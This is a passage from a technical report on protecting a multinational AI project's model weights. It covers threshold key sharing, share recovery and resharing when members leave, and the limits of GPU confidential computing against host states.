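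A state can do better by splitting its share again among its own agencies. In the three-of-five example, member 5 holds the share 20. Suppose it wants any two of three agencies to be able to use this share. It draws the random number 6, and the polynomial 20 + 6x, taken modulo 31, gives the agencies 26, 1 and 7. The first two could recover the share by computing 2 × 26 − 1 = 51, which is 20 modulo 31. But they don't have to recover it, because each agency can compute a partial decryption with its own number, and the results combine into the state's part just as the states' parts combine into the full decryption.

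If each agency has the same 10% risk of theft and 1% annual risk of loss, the chance that a thief gets the state's share falls to 2.8%, and the annual chance of losing it falls to 0.03%. Both figures assume the agencies' risks are independent, which is optimistic for offices that share suppliers, networks and a government. The arrangement also lets two agencies withhold the state's share against the wishes of their own leaders.

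A state could also leave a sealed copy of its share with a neutral holder, such as a central bank outside the project. The internet's root key has recovery shareholders for a similar purpose. If the same bank held readable copies from six states, a single burglary would expose the whole key. Each state should therefore encrypt its copy before handing it over and keep the decryption key somewhere else, although it could then lose that key too.

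Alternatively, the members could create a tenth share that belongs to no state and leave it with the neutral holder. The project would then survive the loss of four states' shares, because the other five and the tenth make six. But five states could also open the weights with the holder's help. In Forethought's plan, the Five Eyes countries could then persuade the holder instead of another founder.

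### Rebuilding a lost share

A quorum can use its own shares to rebuild a missing one, without spare copies and without revealing those shares or the secret. Stinson and Wei (2016), in *Combinatorial Repairability for Threshold Schemes*, adapted this method from an earlier protocol for adding new members. The method uses Lagrange interpolation to find the polynomial's value at the point assigned to the member who lost the share, instead of at zero.

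Suppose member 2 in the three-of-five example loses its share, which was 25, and members 1, 3 and 5 agree to help:

1. Each helper multiplies its share by its Lagrange coefficient for point 2.
2. Each helper splits the product into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and sends one to each of the other helpers.
3. Each helper adds up the three numbers it now has and sends the total to member 2.
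4. Member 2 adds the three totals to get its share.

All the numbers below are modulo 31.

| Helper | Share × coefficient | Number for member 1 | Number for member 3 | Number for member 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 14 × 12 = 13 | 4 | 19 | 21 |
| Member 3 | 9 × 24 = 30 | 8 | 27 | 26 |
| Member 5 | 20 × 27 = 13 | 17 | 2 | 25 |
| Total sent to member 2 | | 29 | 17 | 10 |

The totals add up to 56, which is 25 modulo 31. If the helpers skipped the second step and sent their products directly, member 2 could divide each product by its public coefficient, learn three shares and recover the secret.

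Rebuilding a lost share takes at least a quorum of helpers. With a quorum of three, if two members could rebuild a third share, they would have three shares and could recover the secret by themselves.

Colluding members gain nothing from the exchange if there are fewer of them than the threshold. Suppose members 1 and 2 collude. They don't know the four numbers that members 3 and 5 kept or sent to each other, and the totals give them only two equations for those four unknowns, so member 3's share could still have any value. The two colluders end up with two shares, the same as before the loss.

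With a threshold of six, the protocol takes 36 short messages, or little more than a kilobyte. Stinson and Wei also describe a method in which members hold overlapping sets of smaller shares, so a helper can send copies of what it has. This takes fewer messages, but only certain groups of helpers can restore a share. The first protocol is more useful for nine states because any six can help.

*A survey and refinement of repairable threshold schemes* (Laing and Stinson, 2018) describes another option, in which the members split every share among themselves in advance. A state that loses its share asks at least six others for their pieces of it, and the helpers don't have to exchange anything with each other. Each of the nine states would store ten numbers instead of one, and would need new pieces whenever the shares changed.

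Stinson and Wei assume that all the helpers follow the protocol. In a real project, one helper might send a false number so that another state ends up with a useless share. That state can detect this by checking its share against the commitments from key generation, but it can't tell who lied. To identify the liar, each helper can publish g raised to each of its random numbers, and the others can check that these values match its known public value and the total it sent.

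Before they repair a share, the members also have to confirm who is asking, because an impostor would receive a genuine share. They should ask how the share went missing. If a thief took it, the members should replace everybody's shares, because repair restores the same number and the thief's copy would still work.

### Destroying shares on purpose

If six of nine shares are needed to decrypt the weights, an attacker must steal six to read them but destroy only four to make them unreadable. Tamper protection makes destruction easier, because an intruder who can't extract a share from an HSM may still be able to trigger its erasure by drilling into the device. Backups at separate sites protect against this kind of sabotage, but share repair stops working once fewer than six shares remain.

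Wiping a share can also protect the project. A state facing invasion could destroy its share before the occupiers reached it, and the other members could rebuild the share after the war.

Four members acting together can use the same method to delete a dangerous model. Destroying the project key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including copies stolen years earlier, whereas ordinary deletion removes only the files the members can find. Because this affects every checkpoint under that key, the members should first have an attested machine use a new project key to rewrap the data keys of any models they want to keep.

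Destroying the shares works as deletion only if no decrypted weights and no spare keys survive, and the members can't search everywhere for either. Decrypted weights may remain on any machine that has run the model, and a training cluster may still have the data keys for recent checkpoints. Precautions against loss make deletion harder to verify, because the members have to account for every backup, every piece held by an agency and every sealed envelope. A share is only 64 characters long in hexadecimal, so an official could keep it on a slip of paper.

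A state that has wiped every copy of its own share needs only three of its eight partners to have done the same, because the remaining five would be one share short of a quorum. But it can't know which partners are telling the truth about having wiped theirs.

Hardware can provide some evidence that a share was destroyed. Benaloh and colleagues propose that devices holding election keys end their signed logs with a statement that they have erased their shares. If the log starts when the share was created and shows that the share never left the device, a device that works correctly has destroyed the only copy. Benaloh and colleagues acknowledge that a device may not perform as advertised, or that someone may compromise the chain of certificates back to its maker. In a joint project, relying on these statements conflicts with letting each state buy its HSM from a maker it trusts. That maker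 could build a device that signs a false statement, so the state's partners would have little reason to trust the statement. A backup also weakens the evidence, because the log will show that a copy left the device.

A state might also avoid the check by claiming that it lost its share before the vote to delete. Benaloh and colleagues anticipate a similar trick in elections, where an administrator declares a working device broken to avoid proving that its share was erased. They propose that the other devices change their shares without it, which makes the excluded share useless. The members of a joint project should do the same whenever they can't confirm a reported loss.

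### Recovery drills

A yearly drill can find a lost share while enough others remain to rebuild it. The drill first tests whether each state still has its share. This test works like the proof that a member attaches to its part of a decryption, except that it involves no wrapped key and the other states choose the number e at random instead of computing it with a hash. Choosing a new e each time prevents the state from replaying an old answer.

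In the example, member 4's share is 28 and its public value is 140. If it picks the random number w = 5, it sends A = 13⁵, or 270 modulo 311. If the others then choose e = 6, it answers with z = 5 + 6 × 28, which is 18 modulo 31. Both 13¹⁸ and 270 × 140⁶ equal 243 modulo 311, so member 4 passes the check.

If the IACR's trustees had taken this test shortly before the vote opened, they would have learned of any key already missing in time to generate new ones.

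The test shows that the state can use its share on that day, but not how many copies exist or whether the backups work. The state should therefore repeat the test from its backup with the main HSM switched off. The officials who would act in an emergency should run the test without help from the engineers who installed the equipment.

In the second part, six states decrypt a harmless test file they have encrypted under the project key. This tests everything from the request to the machine that combines the parts, without involving a model. Two drills with different groups of six can include all nine states. The members should create the file together, so that nobody can pass off a real checkpoint's wrapped key as a test file.

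Opening a test file does not prove that the real checkpoints are still readable. The members can check that each encrypted file hasn't changed since the cluster wrote it by comparing its hash with the signed record. But if the cluster wrapped the wrong data key, the hash will match and the model will still be lost. The cluster can best rule this out immediately after saving, while it still has the data key and the random number it used for wrapping. Its attested software can wrap the data key again with the same random number, confirm that the result is identical, decrypt the file and check its tags, then sign a statement that everything matched. For an older checkpoint without such a statement, the only conclusive test is to open it, which the members could do inside an attested machine that reports only success or failure.

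The members should keep drill results among themselves. An enemy that learned two states had lost their shares would know it needed to destroy only two more.

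## When a member leaves or joins

A joint project could last for decades, and its membership would probably change. The members can change every share without changing the project key. They can refresh the shares, which keeps the group and threshold the same, or reshare the key to a different group or with a different threshold. Either method makes a single stolen or leftover share useless, but a quorum that kept its old shares can still use the key.

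### Refreshing the shares

A thief could steal one share every three years and store them until it had a quorum of six. To prevent this, Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995) proposed replacing the shares at regular intervals in *Proactive secret sharing*. If a secret lasts five years, refreshing the shares weekly gives a thief one week to collect a quorum instead of five years.

In a refresh, the members share the number zero and add the result to what they have:

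1. Each member picks a random polynomial whose constant term is zero, and sends every other member its value at that member's point.
2. Each member adds all the values, including its own, to its old share.
3. Each member erases the old share and the values it added.

The secret is the constant term of the shared polynomial. Each member's new polynomial has a constant term of zero, so adding these polynomials to the shared one keeps the secret the same and makes every other coefficient random again. In the three-of-five example with the secret 7, suppose the members' polynomials add up to x + 2x². All numbers below are modulo 31.

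| Member | Old share | Amount added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 28 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 24 | 13 |

With their new shares, members 1, 3 and 5 compute 29 × 17 + 22 × 30 + 12 × 13 = 1,309, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 31. A thief who has the old shares of members 1 and 3 and the new share of member 5 gets 760, which leaves 16. To this thief, all 31 possible secrets remain equally likely. But if the thief also finds the 24 that member 5 added, it can subtract 24 from 13, modulo 31, and recover member 5's old share, 20. Herzberg and colleagues therefore count a member that an attacker controls during a refresh as compromised both before and after it.

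Suppose each share has an independent 1% chance of being stolen each year. Without refreshes, the probability that a thief has six of the nine shares after 20 years is about one in 540. With a yearly refresh, it is about one in 600 million, if every state erases its old shares.

A member could sabotage a refresh by dealing values that don't match, or by using a polynomial that changes the secret. Members can detect both using Feldman's commitments. However, Herzberg and colleagues settle disputes by majority and assume that most members are honest. Under a six-of-nine rule, the quorum should withstand five colluding members, who would outvote the other four. The states should therefore stop the refresh if any of them objects, and keep their old shares until all nine have confirmed the new ones and a test file has opened.

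### Resharing to a different group

A refresh can drop a member if the others leave it out, but it can't admit one or change the threshold. Desmedt and Jajodia (1997), in *Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, solved this more general problem, and gave the growth of the United Nations as an example of why an organisation might need it. Each member of an old quorum treats its own share as a secret and splits it among the new group:

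1. Each old member picks a random polynomial whose constant term is its share, with as many coefficients as the new threshold, and sends each new member one value.
2. Each new member multiplies the values by the old members' Lagrange coefficients and adds them up. The total is its new share.
3. The old members erase their shares and the values they sent.

Suppose old members 1, 3 and 5 hold their original shares of 14, 9 and 20 and pass the key to three new members, A, B and C, with a threshold of two. The old members' coefficients are still 29, 22 and 12.

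| Dealt by | Polynomial | Sent to A | Sent to B | Sent to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 14 + 6x | 20 | 26 | 1 |
| Member 3 | 9 + 17x | 26 | 12 | 29 |
| Member 5 | 20 + 10x | 30 | 9 | 19 |
| Weighted total | 7 + 17x | 24 | 10 | 27 |

A's share, for example, is 29 × 20 + 22 × 26 + 12 × 30 = 1,512, which is 24 modulo 31. A and B could now recover the secret by computing 2 × 24 − 10 = 38, which is 7 modulo 31, though nobody computed it during the handover. If the old members publish commitments, everyone can check that the constant term each one dealt matches its known public value.

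The public key stays the same, so the cluster can keep encrypting checkpoints and the new group can open the old ones. *PIVOT* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2026) uses resharing for the same reason in a quantum-resistant design for services that keep one key for many years. Operators of these services can replace machines or change the threshold without re-encrypting any data.

If a state joins in the tenth year and receives a share of the existing key, it gets a say over every checkpoint since the first. If the founders don't want that, they can give the newcomer a share only in a new key, which the cluster uses to encrypt checkpoints from then on.

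Another way to admit a newcomer is to give it a point on the current polynomial and then refresh everyone's shares. This is risky because the old and new groups both hold usable shares during the handover. Hacking Distributed's *Decentralize Your Secrets with CHURP* (2019) describes an attacker who controls two old members and a newcomer, and so has enough shares to break a three-of-five key.

*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) prevents this by raising the threshold during the handover. If an attacker may control up to t members of each group, rebuilding the key normally takes t + 1 shares, but during the handover it takes 2t + 1. The protocol hides the key in a polynomial with two variables, with powers up to t in one and 2t in the other. The members switch to shares that use the higher powers, refresh them, and switch back.

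With nine states and a threshold of five, t is four, so the handover would need all nine. The protocol doesn't support a threshold of six, because it assumes that fewer than half of each group are dishonest. Oasis, a blockchain network, uses CHURP in the design of its key manager. CHURP's main advantage is needing far less communication in large groups, but for nine states, Desmedt and Jajodia's method takes at most 81 short messages.

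### Why resharing does not expel anyone

Resharing lets the new group use the key but does not invalidate the old group's shares. In the example, members 1, 3 and 5 can still combine 14, 9 and 20 to get 7 unless enough of them have erased their shares.

Suppose one state leaves a six-of-nine project and the other eight reshare the key among themselves, again with a threshold of six. The leaver's old share can't be combined with the new shares, because they lie on a different polynomial. But if five of the eight kept their old shares, those five and the leaver can still decrypt the weights. They can also decrypt checkpoints the cluster writes after the exit, because it still encrypts them under the same public key.

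Raising the threshold has the same weakness. If the members move from six of nine to eight of nine, any six who kept their old shares can ignore the new rule.

The old shares could also come entirely from former members. Suppose six states leave one by one over 20 years, and the remaining members reshare after each exit. If every state erased its old share each time, the six former members have shares from six different polynomials, which don't combine. But if each of them secretly kept its founding share, they have a quorum, and the three remaining states can't stop them from using it.

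Preventing this doesn't require every member to be honest. Desmedt and Jajodia write that the old shares become useless if a group large enough to block the old quorum erases its shares. In a six-of-nine project, that group is four states, so if four of the eight remaining states erase their old shares, it doesn't matter whether the departing state erases its own.

As with deleting a model, no state can verify that another has erased its old share. An old share might be valuable in a future dispute, so an intelligence service has good reason to keep one. Sharma and Srivastava list secure erasure among the assumptions behind their security proof, so the proof applies only if members do erase their old shares.

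### Replacing the project key

A stronger remedy is for the remaining members to generate a new project key. Once the cluster encrypts with the new key's public half, the old shares can't decrypt later checkpoints, no matter how many survive.

An attested machine would have to decrypt each checkpoint already in storage, encrypt it with a fresh data key and wrap that key under the new project key. Rewrapping the old data key, though enough for a routine change of algorithm, would not be enough here, because someone who had saved the old wrapped key could use six old shares to recover the data key and open the unchanged file. At 3 gigabytes per second on one processor core, decrypting and re-encrypting 100 checkpoints of 2 terabytes would take about 37 hours, but many cores could share the work. A quorum under the old key must approve the re-encryption, so the members should finish it before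 too many holders have left.

The new key does nothing about files that somebody copied before the change. Those copies still open with the old key.

| Response to an exit | Later checkpoints | Checkpoints in storage | Copies made before the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resharing | Six old shares open them | Six old shares open them | Six old shares open them |
| New key for later checkpoints | Safe from old shares | Six old shares open them | Six old shares open them |
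| New key and re-encrypted files | Safe from old shares | Safe from old shares once the project deletes the old files | Six old shares open them |

Replacing the key after every exit is therefore worth the trouble, mainly to protect future models. The members should still reshare the old key and erase their old shares, because nothing else protects copies already outside their control.

Signing keys are easier to deal with. If the members only reshared the signing key, six old shares could still approve a deployment, so they should generate a new key and have the servers reject the old one. If each member signs with its own key, the project only has to remove the departing member's public key from each server's list.

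### The League of Entropy

The League of Entropy, a coalition that runs the public random-number source drand, has been resharing live keys since at least 2020. Its servers, called nodes, produce a threshold signature at fixed intervals, and the hash of each signature is the random number. The data-storage network Filecoin uses these numbers to choose who adds the next block to its blockchain.

The drand website puts the League's membership at 15 independent organisations. Some run more than one node and therefore hold more than one share. In February 2026, drand's status page listed three nodes run by one company, Protocol Labs. According to drand's *Concepts*, the threshold must be more than half the number of nodes, so a network of 15 nodes would need a threshold of at least eight.

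The League of Entropy votes on new members every quarter, as drand (2021) explained when a blockchain organisation joined. Candidates first run a node on a test network. The League's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance*, a page of funding milestones, lists a resharing ceremony for each quarter up to the end of 2026.

In a ceremony, the old nodes deal pieces of their shares to the new group, much as in Desmedt and Jajodia's protocol. Each new node checks its pieces and reports any that fail, and the dealer must then publish the disputed piece so everyone can check it. The public key never changes, so people who use the random numbers don't have to do anything.

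Several ceremonies have gone wrong:

- **July 2020:** A test network dropped some departing members and expected to have nine left, but drand (2020) reported that it ended up with eight.
- **December 2020:** The League tried to expand its main network from 18 nodes to 22, with a threshold of 12. drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020) records that a bug stopped the attempt without interrupting the service. The League succeeded a week later.
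- **February 2024:** A test network stopped for about 45 minutes before a planned resharing, and the organisers abandoned the ceremony.

The problems behind the 2024 failure had built up over months. McClurg (2024) writes in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February* that the network started with 12 nodes and a threshold of seven. Two nodes failed to complete the previous ceremony, one operator stopped updating its software, and a new employee at another overwrote its key by mistake, which left eight nodes. Connection problems during an upgrade then reduced the number of available nodes below seven. After the network recovered, more bugs blocked the resharing, and by then some participants in Asia were working past midnight. McClurg wrote that members had "ceremony fatigue" after many ceremonies.

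A more serious flaw came to light on 18 February 2025. Software released the previous June let one node issue commands on behalf of others. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, explains that a rogue operator could have run repeated resharings, accepting the terms in other members' names. Each time it could have removed nodes and lowered the threshold, until its own nodes could recover the private key. The developers released a fix the next day. They found no sign that anyone had used the flaw, and an attack would have been obvious to many participants. Reviewers had read every line of the new version and auditors had examined its cryptography, but the change ran to 70,000 lines and the flaw went unnoticed.

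For a joint AI project, resharing is thus more dangerous than decryption, because a fraudulent resharing gives away the key to every checkpoint, while a fraudulent decryption opens only one. Each state's HSM should display the proposed members and threshold, require that state's officials to approve them on the device, and reject any threshold below an agreed minimum.

The League has also replaced a key. Randamu, the company that maintains drand, announced that the League had voted to close one network and start another with a new key, after finding that the old network's signature function didn't comply with the standard. While users moved to the new network, the League cut the old one from 21 nodes to 14 and its threshold from 11 to eight. Once they had moved, the old key had no further use. A joint AI project can't fully retire its old key, because that key will always open any checkpoints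 that somebody copied.

### Terms for leaving

The draft treaty in Forethought's plan has no clause on withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and it must give at least 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state could still hold a valid share and use the time to copy files. The members should agree in advance that when a state gives notice, they will immediately reshare the key without that state and then replace the key.

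The departing state could return its hardware security module (HSM) or destroy it in front of witnesses. Requiring destruction is more realistic, because many states would refuse to hand a security device to foreign engineers. Destroying the HSM prevents its later use, but doesn't prevent the use of any copy of the share. The project's safety should instead depend on four of the remaining states erasing their old shares.

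**Encrypted files.** A departing member should delete its encrypted checkpoints, but its partners can't confirm that either. The project could avoid this by never giving members full copies, but then the other founders would have nothing to decrypt if the United States seized the data centres. Krawczyk's method is a compromise in which each member stores only a sixth of the encrypted file.

A state that paid for part of the training may demand a copy of the weights when it leaves. Granting this would amount to a release, and would give every member a reason to leave as soon as training finished. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the organisation owns the models, which supports refusing. The departing state could instead get its investment back or keep using the model on the project's own servers. These terms might also persuade states to join, since a state that risked losing everything on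 exit would have reason to stay out.

**Several exits at once.** If four of nine members leave together, the other five can't decrypt anything under the old key or reshare it, because both take six shares. The treaty should require departing members to take part in a resharing before their exit takes effect, but four states that leave in anger may refuse. Giving a tenth share to a neutral holder would let the remaining five reshare without them, but, as described earlier, any five states could then decrypt the weights with the holder's help.

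The treaty also needs a rule for the new threshold. If the threshold is two thirds of the members, rounded up, it stays at six with eight members but falls to five with seven. If two of the four founders outside the Five Eyes left, the Five Eyes could then open the weights alone. A fixed threshold of six would prevent this, but would let any two of the seven remaining members block a release.

**Expulsion.** Six members can reshare the key without the other three at any time, even if the treaty forbids it. The treaty should set out the grounds for expulsion and what the expelled states receive. The three expelled states would need only three more old shares to open the weights.

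A founder that leaves may keep one of the project's data centres. The treaty could require the host to stop the model, wipe the machines in front of inspectors, and sell or surrender the chips before its exit takes effect. The members could also stop renewing the approvals that keep data keys available there. But if the host refuses to shut the model down, the decrypted weights will stay on its machines, and neither resharing nor a new project key can remove them.

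## Weights in the clear inside accelerators

When six members release a data key, the attested machine decrypts the checkpoint and copies the weights into its accelerators, usually GPUs. The weights then sit unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the processor. The processor reads weights from this memory to compute each word or piece of a word that the model generates. The members' shares no longer protect this copy, because anyone who can read the memory gets the weights without a key.

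The processor needs unencrypted weights because ordinary encryption changes the numbers in a way that makes arithmetic on them give wrong results. Suppose a weight is 3 and the input is 5, so the product should be 15. AES-GCM hides the weight by flipping some of its bits. If it flips the bits worth 4 and 2, the 3 becomes a 5. The chip then computes 5 × 5 = 25, and flipping the same bits back gives 31 instead of 15. Some forms of encryption do preserve arithmetic, but computing with them is much slower.

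### How many GPUs hold a full copy

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes. NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of HBM, according to NVIDIA's specifications, so four of them can hold the whole model. The B200, from the previous Blackwell generation, has 183 gigabytes of usable memory.

| GPU | Usable memory | GPUs per copy at one byte per weight | GPUs per copy at two bytes per weight |
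|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 183 GB | 6 | 11 |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 4 | 7 |

These are minimums. The GPUs also need memory for the conversations they are handling, so an operator would normally spread the model over more GPUs.

A rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for 20 copies of the model. Japan, one of Forethought's nine founders, is to get a national AI centre with 27,500 Rubin GPUs. At four GPUs per copy, that centre could hold 6,875 copies, any one of which would give a thief the full weights.

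### NVIDIA's confidential mode, step by step

An ordinary server gives its operator several ways to read the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites one attack that reconstructed a neural network exactly by monitoring traffic between the CPU and the GPU. Another used a modified driver to copy the contents of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) while the model kept running.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is meant to prevent this. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe it for NVIDIA, and Gu and colleagues, from IBM and Ohio State University, investigated it from outside. It works roughly as follows:

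1. When the GPU starts, circuits built into it check that NVIDIA signed the firmware, and refuse to run anything else.
2. The server's main processor, made by Intel or AMD, runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine. This is a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so the operator's own software can't read it.
3. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on session keys.
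4. The GPU signs an attestation that lists its identity, firmware and security settings. The signing key derives from a secret that NVIDIA burned into the chip at the factory. The virtual machine checks the attestation before it uses the GPU.
5. The GPU sets aside most of its memory, for example 90%, as a protected region and blocks direct access from outside.
6. The virtual machine encrypts the weights and places them in a buffer that the operator can see. The GPU fetches them, decrypts them and stores them in the protected region.
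7. Before another customer can use the GPU, it wipes its memory.

Newer servers can encrypt the link, so they don't need the buffer. Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the traffic between them, which matters when a model is too large for one GPU.

In a joint project, the members' key servers would have to check the attestations of both the main processor and the GPU. The virtual machine would decrypt the checkpoint, so the data key and the weights would both pass through the main processor.

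Most of the design is secret, so Gu and colleagues pieced it together from patents, talks, experiments and the one component whose source code is public. They could not determine which of two processors inside the GPU produces the attestation. In a later presentation, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) counted 44 session keys and found that the GPU hides 99.78% of its control registers from the host. They also found unencrypted details about the commands sent to the GPU, which could reveal something about the workload but not the weights.

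For nine states, the secrecy of the design may be a bigger problem than these leaks. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American, so eight of the states would be relying on a system they can't inspect, made by companies in the ninth. A GPU will accept any firmware that carries NVIDIA's signature, so a secret government order to NVIDIA is as much a danger as one to an HSM maker.

### Protected but not encrypted

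Confidential mode leaves HBM unencrypted. Gu and colleagues explain that a firewall in the chip controls who may read the protected region, but the weights are stored there in plaintext. NVIDIA's threat model, its list of the attacks it tries to stop, excludes opening the chip package and probing the connections between processor and memory, which NVIDIA considers highly impractical.

Jain and colleagues give a different reason, which is that encrypting HBM would slow every read too much. A Rubin GPU can read 19.2 terabytes per second. One core of a recent server CPU can process about 13.9 gigabytes per second with AES-256-GCM, so keeping up with a single GPU would take nearly 1,400 such cores. Dedicated circuits would be far more efficient, and CPUs already use them to encrypt their own, slower memory, but they would still take up space and power on the GPU.

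A firewall is weaker than encryption because anyone who gets past it through a firmware flaw, or reaches the memory by probing, has the weights immediately. If the memory were encrypted, they would still need the key. Jain and colleagues warn that both attacks remain possible on GPUs in confidential mode.

Some publications suggest otherwise. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as "encrypted and integrity-protected" in GPU memory as well as on the links. But that study measures speed and assumes the security, and the encrypted channels it lists are all connections: the link to the GPU, the command channel and the traffic between GPUs. *Confidential AI Solutions*, on NVIDIA's website, is worded more carefully. It states that the system "protects" GPU memory, which is accurate if protection means a firewall rather than encryption.

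The Rubin generation extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes a single security domain that covers 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and the connections between them, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts all of these connections. This suits large models, which have to be spread over many GPUs. However, NVIDIA's technical description of the Rubin GPU doesn't mention HBM encryption, so a joint project should assume the weights are still readable there.

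### The effect on speed

Confidential mode used to slow models down enough to deter operators. Jain and colleagues cite a delay of 10 to 20% and believe that most operators don't use the mode. In measurements on Blackwell GPUs with well-configured software, confidential mode reduced throughput by only 1 to 3% when running a model, and by less than 1% on a single GPU. Training slows down more, as described earlier.

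Standard software can still lose 30 to 40% of its performance in confidential mode. Each time the main processor sends the GPU a task, the encrypted command channel adds about 12 microseconds, and a model may need hundreds of tasks to produce one word. In a test with 181 tasks per step, confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled all the tasks into one, confidential mode made the step only 4% longer.

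The GPU's own calculations ran at almost full speed, as expected if it reads unencrypted weights. The encrypted link to each GPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second, so loading a 1,000-gigabyte model split across eight B200s would take about 13 seconds. A joint project therefore has little reason to leave confidential mode off. The mode stops an operator who has only software access from reading the weights, and anyone else would have to find a flaw or attack the hardware.

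### What TEE.fail obtained

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, disclosed a physical attack on the main processors this system depends on. They carried it out with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

Researchers extracted the attestation keys from fully patched Intel servers, which let them sign false statements that any computer was a genuine protected machine. They also passed off an NVIDIA attestation from one computer as coming from another, and ran GPU workloads without protection while still passing NVIDIA's checks.

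Chuang and colleagues also used the attack against Secret, a blockchain network that promises confidential transactions and gives all its validating machines the same master key. They obtained that key by attacking a protected program on one machine directly, without a forged attestation. With the same attack, they extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

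They did not read a GPU's memory, and a thief of model weights might not need to. Suppose the members approve a deployment, and the host answers their key servers with a forged attestation. Each server sends its part of the decryption to what looks like a protected machine, but the host's ordinary software receives the parts, combines them and decrypts the checkpoint. The host now has the six governments' model, even though the threshold cryptography worked correctly. A forged attestation exposes only the checkpoints that the members agree to open.

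The makers do not plan to fix this. In *TEE.fail* (2025), its reply to the researchers, Intel says that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for offering no mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also told the researchers that an update could not change how existing processors encrypt memory.

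This position makes sense for the makers' usual customers. A hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company is mainly worried about hackers and a few dishonest employees, and can rely on the company to guard its buildings. The attack matters most to customers who use confidential computing because they don't trust the operator.

Chuang and colleagues describe two remedies, which several blockchain projects are now adopting. One is to check that a machine is in a secure data centre before giving it any secrets. The other, which is stricter, is to admit only listed processors that the customer knows are in secure places.

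### Why the host state is the hard case

Restricting the weights to a list of approved processors would keep them from a thief with an unapproved server and from member states that don't host the machines. It would not keep them from a host state, which has the approved processors in its own buildings. No site on a host's territory is secure against that host.

One compromised server is enough to expose the whole model, since a full copy fits in a server with eight B200s. The host could report a server as broken, work on it for a month and then return it to service. Servers in large clusters fail so often that one more missing would not attract attention. The members can make this harder by permanently barring any processor that leaves the inspectors' sight, though they would have to scrap some working machines.

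The GPU package is harder to attack, but the assumption that nobody will open it comes from commercial computing. A government may have a semiconductor laboratory, and it can buy identical GPUs to practise on. It would have to read the memory while the chip was running, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. It would also have to do this for every GPU holding a different part of the model, which means at least four Rubin packages. This would be difficult, but a state could justify spending a great deal on it if training its own model would cost billions of dollars.

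A host country where the chip makers are based has easier ways to get at the weights, since it can demand design documents, test equipment or a signature on special firmware. In Forethought's plan, the United States would have all these advantages and half the computing capacity.

Deploying the model also weakens the quorum without a vote. Opening a stored checkpoint takes six of the nine members, but once the model is running in all nine countries, any member that can defeat the protections on its own hardware can take the weights alone.

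### Faults in GPU memory

Some attacks on GPU memory need no physical access. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. *GPUHammer* (2025) produced eight such changes on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. It produced none on an A100, a data-centre GPU with HBM2e, an older form of HBM.

In 2026 several teams turned these faults into ways of taking control. heise online's *GPUBreach* reports that one attack could take over the whole computer and read other programs' secret keys. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then described an attack that changed up to 23,500 times as many bits as GPUHammer, and showed that it can succeed even with error correction, NVIDIA's main recommended defence, switched on. All four GPU models tested in *GPUThor* use GDDR6 memory.

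Large AI models run on GPUs with HBM, so these attacks do not directly threaten a joint project. However, the A100 result covers only one older GPU, so it is weak evidence about HBM4, the memory used in Rubin. The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU. This is a better reason for confidence, because the project can prevent it by allowing only approved software and never sharing its GPUs with other customers.

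### Limiting sites and outgoing data

Since every host can attack its own machines, the project could run the model in fewer countries. With a single site, only one government could take the running weights. But if that government seized the site, its partners would have nowhere to run the model, which is the situation Forethought wants to avoid. Two sites, one in the United States and one in another founding country, would be a reasonable compromise. The second site could be ready to start but hold only encrypted checkpoints until the members needed it.

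The members can also limit how fast data leaves a site. Weights are so much larger than the text a model produces that a connection can be fast enough for using the model but far too slow for copying out the weights. If a site serving a few hundred researchers had an outgoing link of 10 kilobytes per second, sending out 1,000 gigabytes would take more than three years.

A popular public service needs a faster link. If the model writes a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, at about four bytes each, the link has to carry 4 megabytes per second. At that rate, a complete copy of the weights could leave in under three days, or sooner if a thief first converted them to a less precise format. The project should therefore keep research models at sites with slow links, and compare the data leaving a busy site with the text its users received.

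This works well against hackers and some insiders, who need the network to get the weights out, but the host can carry them out on a disk.

### Joint custody and sealed machines

Putting guards, cameras and locks from several states in the data centre would make secret work on the machines much harder. The inspectors should check that the approved chips are still in place, keep failed parts under joint lock, and watch staff destroy them. They also need to watch the repair area, because the host has the best excuse to open a server there.

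The host could still expel the inspectors, but that would openly break the treaty. The other members could then react, provided that something removed the weights from the machines before the host's engineers reached them.

In a tamper-responding enclosure like the one Petrie and Aarne propose, sensors in the walls would detect drilling or opening and cut the power, which would erase the weights from HBM. To load them again, the host would need fresh parts from six members. TEE.fail shows that the enclosure should contain the main processor and its memory as well as the accelerator, because an attacker who gets the data key or the attestation keys from the processor or its memory does not need to open the GPU.

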